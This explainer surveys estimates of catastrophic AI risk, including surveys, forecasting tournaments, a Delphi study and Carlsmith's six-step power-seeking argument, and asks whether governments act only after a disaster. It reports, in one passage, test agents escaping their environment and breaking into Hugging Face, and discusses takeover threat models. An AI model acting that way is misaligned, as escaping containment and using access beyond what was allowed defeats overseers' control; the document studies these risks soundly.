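# Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI, and whether governments act before a disaster

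## What the risk estimates and the claim about governments say

Estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are probabilities that researchers, company executives and forecasters assign to very bad outcomes, from the deaths of a large part of humanity to a permanent loss of human control over machines. People in the AI industry half-jokingly call their own estimate their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". These figures were mostly a specialist topic until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. His post drew over 110 million views on the social network X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The estimates often come with the political claim that governments respond to disasters they can see but not to forecasts of disaster.

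### The public numbers

The best-known estimates cover almost the whole scale from 0 to 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios explainer from the week of Coxon's resignation, attributes the highest figure in circulation, 99.99%, to Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. That figure is also the least specified, because Axios doesn't say when he gave it or what event he had in mind.

The same explainer gives Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a range of 10 to 25% for "a catastrophic outcome". His clearest dated statement came on 17 September 2025, when an interviewer at a Washington conference asked for his p(doom). Amodei said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. His answer was broader than the question, which was about the destruction of humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO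 gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) took it to cover threats to societal systems and badly misused AI as well as existential risks. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on the danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised it as a warning of "civilization-level damage" unless someone intervenes quickly and intelligently, though such damage could leave most people alive.

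Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly backed Coxon. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes his post, where he puts the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%.

Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for research on machine learning, has given figures for two different events. In a CBS interview in April 2025, he estimated a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems will take control away from people, but called this a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He was more confident only that the probability is between 1% and 99%. On 9 September 2026, a BBC presenter asked him about Hubinger's event, the death of all humans within a decade. Hinton answered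 that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reported that he also called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. On the same day, Axios presented his older 10 to 20% estimate as the chance of human extinction, although he had given it for a takeover.

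Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates these probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling", a remark that Axios quotes beside his number. He gives numbers anyway because they convey that the risk is serious, and he points out that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. On that account, his 10% is more a warning than a measurement, and the difference between it and somebody else's 15% deserves little weight.

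Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is at the low end. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. LeCun also regards any figure as a wild guess, but he calls the catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios. By 1 October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Lists of p(doom) values tend to place him near zero, which is a fair reading of his remarks, though neither contains a percentage.

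### What such a probability means

The numbers above are degrees of belief, which express how strongly a person expects an event on a scale from 0 (it certainly will not happen) to 1 (it certainly will). They cannot be frequencies, such as an insurer's count of house fires divided by the number of houses, because there is no series of planets that built superhuman AI to count. If a person's degree of belief in an event is 10%, a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if it occurs is 10 dollars. Such a ticket is of little use for human extinction, since no one would be left to collect the money. Forecasters are usually checked for calibration, meaning whether events they give 10% happen about one time in ten, but no one would be left to do this after an extinction either.

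Two people can assign different probabilities to an event on the same evidence without either making an arithmetical error, but each person's own probabilities must be consistent with one another. For example, if one event cannot happen without another, the first cannot be more probable than the second.

A probability also has to refer to a clearly defined event, so a risk question needs to specify the harm threshold, the deadline, AI's causal role and any conditions the forecaster assumes.

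"Doom" has no agreed meaning, so the harm threshold behind an estimate matters. Here, a global catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive at its start within five years, or roughly 800 million people at today's population. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control. A plague that killed 15% of humanity, followed by a full recovery, would be only a global catastrophe. An AI takeover without bloodshed could be existential and still fall below the death threshold. The event an estimate refers to can change as people repeat it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a New Delhi audience in February 2026 that AI's creators put a 25% chance on killing "every single person on Earth", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks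 at New Delhi summit* (2026). Amodei gave the same percentage, but for things going badly.

Deadlines get lost just as easily. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "next decade" correctly and a few lines later restates it as "by 2030", which cuts his ten years to about four. Coxon's own warning did run to the end of the decade, so the two statements may simply have merged. Russell's New Delhi speech contains a costlier slip of the same kind. He compared AI with European nuclear plants, which Mint says must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million per year, and concluded that AI is "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". The AI figures have no period attached, so the comparison lacks a common unit. If the yearly risk *r* stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

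1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A 25% chance spread over ten years then corresponds to about 2.8% a year, and the same chance over a century to about 0.29% a year. These are about 280,000 and 29,000 times the nuclear limit. Both gaps are enormous, so Russell's point about engineering standards still holds. But his factor is impossibly high, because even a probability of 1 is only 10 million times one in 10 million.

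The estimates also depend on what counts as "caused by AI." Axios describes two broad routes, in which people either turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. A forecaster who counts only the second will give a lower number. The boundary is hard to draw in practice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun says that the agents did what their designers built them to do and that people had failed to isolate the environment properly. Someone who reasons this way could classify a far deadlier version of the incident as human error.

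Risk estimates mislead most when reports leave out their conditions. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, made a conditional statement quoted by Axios, saying he expects a permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Russell likewise says that company chiefs put the odds of extinction at 10 to 50% if they succeed in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most intellectual work. Suppose a person sees a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2040, a 20% chance of extinction if it does, and almost no chance of extinction without it. Her unconditional estimate of extinction is 0.5 × 0.2, or about 10%, and a journalist could truthfully report either that figure or the conditional 20%.

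The table sets the public statements against these requirements.

| Speaker and date | Figure | Harm | Deadline | AI's role | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, undated | 99.99% | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | open | none |
| Hinton, April 2025 | 10–20% | AI systems take control | none | AI acts by itself | none |
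| Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | all humans die | ten years | open | none |
| Hinton, September 2026 | about 10% | all humans die | ten years | AI acts by itself | none |
| Christiano, September 2026 | no number | permanent loss of control | none | AI escapes control | superintelligence without more robust alignment |
| LeCun, October 2026 | no number | extinction | none | open | none |

Only Hubinger's figure and Hinton's answer to the BBC concern the same harm and the same deadline. These two are not independent, because the presenter had asked Hinton to react to Hubinger's number. The cluster of expert estimates around 10 to 25% is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

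One person can also produce much of the spread by estimating different outcomes. Suppose a researcher considers the next ten years, counts only events in which AI is the main cause, and assumes no special condition. She gives 40% to an AI event that kills at least 50 people, 5% to a global catastrophe, and 1% to extinction within the five-year limit. Her estimates are consistent because each worse outcome also counts as an instance of the milder one, and she gives it a lower probability. They imply a 60% chance that no AI event kills as many as 50 people, a 35% chance that the worst event does but falls short of a global catastrophe, a 4% chance of a global catastrophe with survivors, and a 1% chance of extinction. One newspaper could quote her 40% and call her an alarmist, while another could quote her 1% and call her a sceptic.

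Organisers of surveys and forecasting tournaments try to define the event in advance, then ask many people the same question. They choose some forecasters, called domain experts, for their knowledge of the subject, which here is usually AI. Others, called superforecasters, are chosen for their record of accuracy on short-run questions, whatever the subject.

### The claim about governments

The claim about governments has a strong form, that they act on catastrophic AI risk only after a visible catastrophe, and a weak form, that they are much more likely to act after one. The strong form is false if even one government adopts a serious, binding measure beforehand because of the risk of catastrophe. One such measure would not refute the weak form, which compares how often governments act with and without a disaster, so testing it requires a record of both. Under either form, a government might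 still do nothing, or something useless, after a catastrophe.

The best-known statement of the claim reaches the public through Russell. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports his remarks at an event in New Delhi in February 2026. He said the head of a leading AI company had told him in private that, with scenarios so grim, "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels gives Russell's fuller version, from July 2026. In that version, the executive does not think governments will intervene "until there's a Chernobyl-scale disaster", and prefers such a disaster to a larger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe that would follow if governments stayed out. The February version treats a disaster as sufficient for regulation,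 but the July version treats it as necessary, which is the strong claim.

The report is second-hand, and Russell has not named the executive. Every retelling relies on Russell's account, so the retellings don't corroborate it. Gilman, who recorded the July conversation, goes well beyond it in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* when he writes that "the industry's own leadership" has concluded that regulation probably requires a mass casualty event. Russell had described one man's opinion. Even if the report is accurate, it shows only what one executive believes about politics, and running an AI company gives him no special authority on that subject.

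The belief fits the executives' situation as Russell describes it. In The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he said that they want to "disarm" but that investors would fire any of them who stopped alone. That leaves governments as the only party able to stop everyone. The belief is also convenient for someone who intends to keep building. Russell does not act as if the strong claim were true. He told the newspaper that he had come to the New Delhi summit because it helps if governments understand the issue.

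Hinton has also made a milder prediction. In autumn 2026 he told the Guardian that an AI "Chernobyl" could come that year or the next and might be enough to make people take notice, according to 444's Hungarian-language report, *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). His examples were a worldwide power cut and a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. He said humanity would recover and world leaders, except Donald Trump, would come to their senses. Some of the coverage left out his hedges. 444's headline has Hinton expecting the event within 14 months, and the summary of Landymore (2026), *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, calls it "only a matter of time".

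Disasters of this kind fall far below the threshold for a global catastrophe, which is 800 million deaths. In the conversation with Gilman, Russell said Chernobyl caused about 4,000 deaths and cost roughly a trillion dollars in today's money, while Covid-19 caused 20 million deaths and cost 16 trillion dollars. Chernobyl's death toll is one two-hundred-thousandth of the threshold, and Covid's is one fortieth. The disaster that supposedly moves governments to act is therefore a separate, smaller event than the catastrophe forecasters estimate, though it could change the odds of that catastrophe.

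The invented researcher puts the chance of a deadly AI event at 40% and the chance of a global catastrophe at 5%. These estimates imply that if a deadly event occurs, there is a 12.5% chance (5 ÷ 40) that a global catastrophe is among the results. Suppose she comes to believe that governments would respond to the first deadly event with effective controls, and so halves the 12.5%. Her estimate of a global catastrophe then falls from 5% to 2.5%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI. This revision assumes that a smaller disaster, often called a warning shot, comes first and leaves time to respond.

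If governments do not act on forecasts, better forecasts will change little. If nobody can check the forecasts, governments may have a defensible reason to wait for firmer evidence. That reason is weakest where the first firm evidence could be the catastrophe itself. In the interview that Common Dreams reports, Hinton says "you don't get a second chance" after an AI takeover.

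## How the probability estimates are obtained

Most publicly quoted probabilities come from interviews, where the speaker chooses which event to estimate and nobody asks how they arrived at the number. Researchers who want comparable numbers instead use elicitation, a set procedure for getting people to state their beliefs as probabilities. They usually report the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. Elicitation methods differ in who answers, how long they think, whether they see other people's answers, and what they stand to gain by being right.

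### Surveys of AI researchers

The simplest method is to survey as many researchers as possible. Katja Grace led such surveys at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the autumn 2023 survey, which was the largest survey of AI researchers they knew of at the time. They wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading venues for AI research, and paid respondents $50 each. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people.

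Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. In the general version, respondents gave the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version added a deadline of 100 years, and the third specified human inability to control future advanced AI systems as the cause.

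Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about high-level machine intelligence, which Grace and colleagues define as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such machines will eventually exist and divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

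| Question in the 2023 wave | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so the version that named loss of control should have received the lower estimate. It received the higher one, as it had in 2022. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was more pessimistic by chance. The estimate was probably higher because naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to picture.

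Answers to the broader question are inconsistent in the opposite direction. Assuming that the machines exist should raise the probability of catastrophe or leave it unchanged, but the mean drops to 9%. People seem to give extinction a lower probability when they have to divide 100% between it and all the good outcomes. A question's wording and format can apparently double the mean without any change in what the respondents know.

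Forecasts of when machines will overtake people shift even more with the way the question is asked. The 2023 respondents as a group gave even odds that machines could do every task better than humans by 2047, but they did not give even odds to the automation of every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Half the respondents named the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and they put even odds on high-level machine intelligence within 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied even odds within 34 years. Grace and colleagues take such effects as a sign that even the group's aggregate answer to any one question is not an accurate guide.

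The choice between mean and median matters too. The 1,321 answers to the general version have a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, and a newspaper can truthfully report either. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

Critics of the surveys more often attack the sample. About 85% of the people Grace contacted did not take part, and those who fear AI may have been more willing to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace responds that the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end of the form, so few can have quit when they saw the questions about extinction. She calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who left early or skipped the question had been among the least worried.

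Her most useful evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, including some who could not remember thinking about the subject at all. Their median estimate was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have filled in the survey to promote a cause. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so AI safety specialists were probably no more than about a tenth of the sample.

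This is good evidence that the sample was not full of activists, but it does less to rule out the possibility that researchers who find talk of extinction silly recognised AI Impacts and deleted the email. When Grace invited people to say why they had declined the 2024 survey, only 12 replied, and two of them said they had declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

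A rough calculation shows how strong a bias would have to be to change the picture. In the 2024 wave, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Suppose that researchers who hold this view were three times as likely to reply as those who do not. If *s* is their true share of the field, their share of the replies is

3*s* ÷ (3*s* + 1 − *s*)

This equals 51% when *s* is about 26%. The median would then fall below 10%, but about a quarter of the field would still give at least 10%. A threefold bias is also hard to explain, because the invitation did not mention risk.

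Some biases would instead lower the estimates. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, but replied at 84% of the average rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that such surveys include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

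Grace concedes that she and her colleagues cannot tell how much of a respondent's 5% is literal extinction. They included disempowerment in the question because they wanted to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity's story even if some people survived, and written comments suggest that many respondents had something other than extinction in mind. People who write that researchers see a 5% chance of extinction are therefore misreading the survey.

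AI Impacts ran the fourth wave of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after they removed people who should not have been on the list. The median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 1,489 people answered, and the mean was 18.2%. The answers varied widely. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more.

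The median doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, which makes the change look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median stays the same for a while and then jumps to the next popular answer. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on which version of the question they saw. In 2024 the pooled share was 51%, just enough to raise the median to 10%. The mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The sample probably included too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find people to survey.

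A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about other harms, such as deepfakes. In the same wave, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI helping to spread false information, while 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry in an open-ended response.

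### A tournament with debate

A survey respondent spends about a quarter of an hour on the whole form. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, tried to get more considered answers with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a contest between 89 superforecasters, whose record covers questions that resolve within about two years, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

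The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read another team's written arguments and had a last chance to revise.

Organisers of ordinary forecasting contests pay for accuracy once the outcome is known. That does not work for a question about 2100, and works even less well for one about extinction. The institute therefore tried bonuses for two things it could measure early: how persuasive a participant's written reasons were, and how accurately the participant predicted other participants' forecasts. The second bonus gives participants a reason to study opposing views. But if a group shares an error, its members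 can still earn that bonus by predicting one another's forecasts correctly.

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. For an AI-caused global catastrophe, the medians were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the superforecasters put it at 9%. For extinction from any cause, the estimates were 6% and 1%.

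Experts and superforecasters differed most on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates was similar for nuclear war. AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI about eight times higher than superforecasters did, and nuclear experts' estimate for extinction from nuclear war was about seven times the superforecasters' (0.55% against 0.074%). Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that debate hardly narrowed these gaps.

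The main weakness is again the sample, this time because the experts look unusual. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI experts with no prior interest in catastrophic risks from AI had little reason to spend months on the tournament. According to a reader who commented on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% and 12% are therefore medians for a group of volunteers and can't be taken as the view of the AI field.

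The debate was also less thorough in practice than its design suggests. In the same discussion, one participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for a response from his dozen teammates, most of whom had anonymous usernames. By then he had forgotten his reasoning and had to work from his notes.

A side experiment showed that estimates can depend heavily on how the question is asked, which is a more serious problem for all of these methods. One group of college graduates gave the probability of extinction from AI as a percentage. Another group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's answers were almost a million times lower. If AI researchers react in the same way, the 5% in the surveys could be a result of the percentage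 format, which draws people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99.

Grace gives three reasons to doubt this. First, someone who really means 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Second, the researchers who have thought most about smarter-than-human machines have had the most time to compare them with other rare dangers, yet their numbers are similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. Third, she knows of only one experiment in which the effect has appeared. An employee of the institute also expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. These arguments are sensible, but none of them is a test of the effect on experts. The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it cannot show which one affected the answers.

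### A standing panel

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute collects newer forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, asking the same people new questions every few weeks. At its launch in 2025, the panel had 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy research, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Repeated questioning lets the institute compare short-run forecasts with events, such as the cybercrime losses the FBI reports each year, but it doesn't help the institute check forecasts for 2100.

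The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. The panel estimated the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe, using the same threshold as in the tournament, but this time the estimates were conditional on the pace of AI progress. Panellists gave one set of probabilities for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and another for rapid progress by 2030, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

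| Median expert, AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. With rapid progress, the median expert gives a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share is roughly 30%.

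The 2% and 10% figures each assume a different kind of AI progress, so neither is the panel's overall estimate of the risk. Calculating an overall estimate requires a probability for each kind of progress. If these are the only two scenarios and rapid progress has a 40% chance, the overall risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%, or 5.2%. If rapid progress has a 10% chance, the overall risk is 2.8%. The figures also don't show that speeding up AI would by itself make the risk five times as high, because forecasters who imagine rapid progress may also picture different companies, laws and rivalries, and their estimates include the effects of those differences.

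Still, many panellists thought speed was dangerous in itself. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether an AI disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity, and some expected smaller "warning" events to lead to protective rules first. When these panellists give a low probability of catastrophe, they are already predicting that governments will respond to a warning and that the response will work.

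The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave an unconditional 12% chance of the same event by the same date. The panel's median is lower even when its members assume very rapid progress, although four years of advances in AI would suggest a higher estimate. The difference is probably due to recruitment, since the panel draws on economists and policy researchers as well as people willing to spend a summer on existential risk. The evidence therefore does not support reading the two figures as a trend of experts becoming calmer about AI.

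### A Delphi study and self-selected groups

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own. This lets them learn from their colleagues without facing the most senior or loudest of them in a meeting. But an expert with an unusual view may move towards the middle just because the others disagree. Agreement in the last round can therefore come from shared evidence or from deference, and readers can't tell which from the final numbers.

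*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study, surveyed 272 experts from several countries on 24 kinds of AI risk, including cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of power. Each expert rated the severity and likelihood only of risks in their own field. The experts considered the five years to 2030 under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and under the other, they take practical and cost-effective steps. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual was above 10%.

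The Delphi experts' estimate is less alarming than it sounds beside the panel's 1% by 2030 with rapid progress, because its threshold for harm is much lower. An outcome counts as catastrophic if it kills more than one million people, causes more than $100 billion in financial losses, or does intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The panel's definition puts the number of deaths at roughly 800 million. Chernobyl cost roughly a trillion dollars by Russell's figure, ten times the Delphi financial threshold, so the Delphi experts were partly estimating the risk of the kind of disaster that the unnamed AI executive hopes will prompt governments to act.

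The 18 probabilities also cannot be combined into one, because the risks overlap and different experts rated different risks. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85%, but if the same event triggered all of them, the chance would be only 10%. Real risks lie somewhere in between, since a large cyberattack, for example, could also count as a failure of dangerous capabilities.

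The organisers also asked every expert to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, though only 26.8% of experts chose them. Centralisation of power was second, with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth when specialists rated severity. Evidently, experts either use different criteria for concern and severity, or know less about risks outside their own field.

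The methods described so far all try to reach beyond people who already worry about AI, with varying success. For a survey from February 2026, the organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an event for leaders in the field of existential risk, instead asked people who already worry. Before the event, they asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

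People who had concluded that the risk was small had little reason to make it their career, and the organisers had less reason to invite them to the summit. The 25% therefore reflects how worried the people who work on the problem are, and it cannot support a claim about what "AI experts" think. The question also did not name AI as the cause, and attendees interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment would not necessarily make the future bad.

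Self-selection can push answers higher still. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey at Harvard in which the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' general question before the event began. The median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, against 5% among the researchers in 2023. Part of the gap has other causes, since the Harvard organisers changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and ran their survey more than two years later. But the gap is so large that the difference in respondents probably explains much of it.

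The same caution applies to a series of interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published after Coxon's resignation. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its 12 interviewees through its own contacts. It acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented and that those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say.

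### Multiplying the steps of an argument

The group methods give readers only a number to dispute. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided one route to catastrophe into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step, assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results. The estimate reflects one person's judgement, and no payment or contest rewards his accuracy, but readers can see the probability he gave to each step.

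His argument concerns AI systems that outperform humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people and resources would help them. The deadline is 2070. The six steps are:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use (40%).
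4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. Their power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power (40%).
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. Carlsmith made this estimate in 2021, and in May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

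Small changes to the inputs have a large effect on the product. It would fall to 1.6% if every step were ten percentage points less likely, and rise to 12.7% if every step were ten points more likely (with the last one capped at 100%). Few people can tell a 40% chance of such an event from a 50% chance, so giving the result to a decimal place greatly overstates its precision.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls a common error in arguments of this form the multiple-stage fallacy. Each step has a probability below 1, so the product shrinks with every step added, and an author who wants a small answer can always divide the argument further. Ten steps at 90% each come to only 35%. Multiplying is valid if each probability really assumes all the earlier steps, but that is hard to do. If safe systems have proved much harder to build than dangerous ones, and companies have strong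 reasons to use the dangerous ones anyway, a trillion-dollar accident should look more likely than it does to a reader today. Suppose a reader fully accounts for this and raises the chance of such damage from 65% to 90%, and the chance that it grows into a permanent loss of power from 40% to 70%. The product becomes about 12%, although her estimates for the first three steps are unchanged.

Carlsmith's calculation also leaves out existential catastrophes that happen after 2070 or that don't involve an AI seeking power for itself. For example, people could use AI to design a pathogen, or a small group could use obedient AI systems to seize permanent control. Even if all six probabilities were right, 5% would therefore be a lower bound on the total existential risk from AI.

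The chain is useful for studying how governments react because it treats a trillion dollars of damage and a permanent loss of power as separate steps. People would presumably have noticed the systems by the time they had done that much damage. Whether the damage then leads to a permanent loss of power depends heavily on whether companies and governments manage to stop or correct the systems, so Carlsmith's 40% for this step is partly a judgement about their response. If a reader believes that a disaster of this size would bring effective controls and halves the 40%, the whole estimate falls to about 2.6%.

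### The results side by side

The table lists the main results. Two medians are directly comparable only if they have the same event, deadline and condition, and even then the respondents may differ.

| Study | Event | Deadline | Condition | Median (unless noted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023, general question | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | none | none | 5% |
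| The same survey, December 2024 | same | none | none | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022, AI experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | none | about 3% |
| Tournament, 2022, superforecasters | same | 2100 | none | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022, AI experts | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | none | 12% |
| Tournament, 2022, superforecasters | same | 2100 | none | 2.13% |
| Standing panel, 2026, experts | same | 2100 | slow AI progress | 2% |
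| Standing panel, 2026, experts | same | 2100 | rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% |
| Delphi study, 2026 | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a civilisational scale | 2030 | business as usual | mean above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause not specified | 2100 | none | 25% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 estimate | existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | none | about 5% (one person; over 10% from May 2022) |

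## Why the estimates differ so widely

Karger and colleagues report that four months of paid debate in the 2022 tournament did not materially change either side's views. The AI experts still put the probability of extinction from AI about eight times higher than the superforecasters did.

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann makes this result puzzling. It concerns people who follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. According to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, they must reach identical probabilities if they started with the same ones and if each person's current probability and rationality are common knowledge. If I know that you are rational and that your estimate is 3%, your estimate is evidence for me, and we keep adjusting until we agree.

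The weak point is the assumption of the same starting probability, or prior. Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds, where a probability of 25% becomes odds of 1 to 3:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

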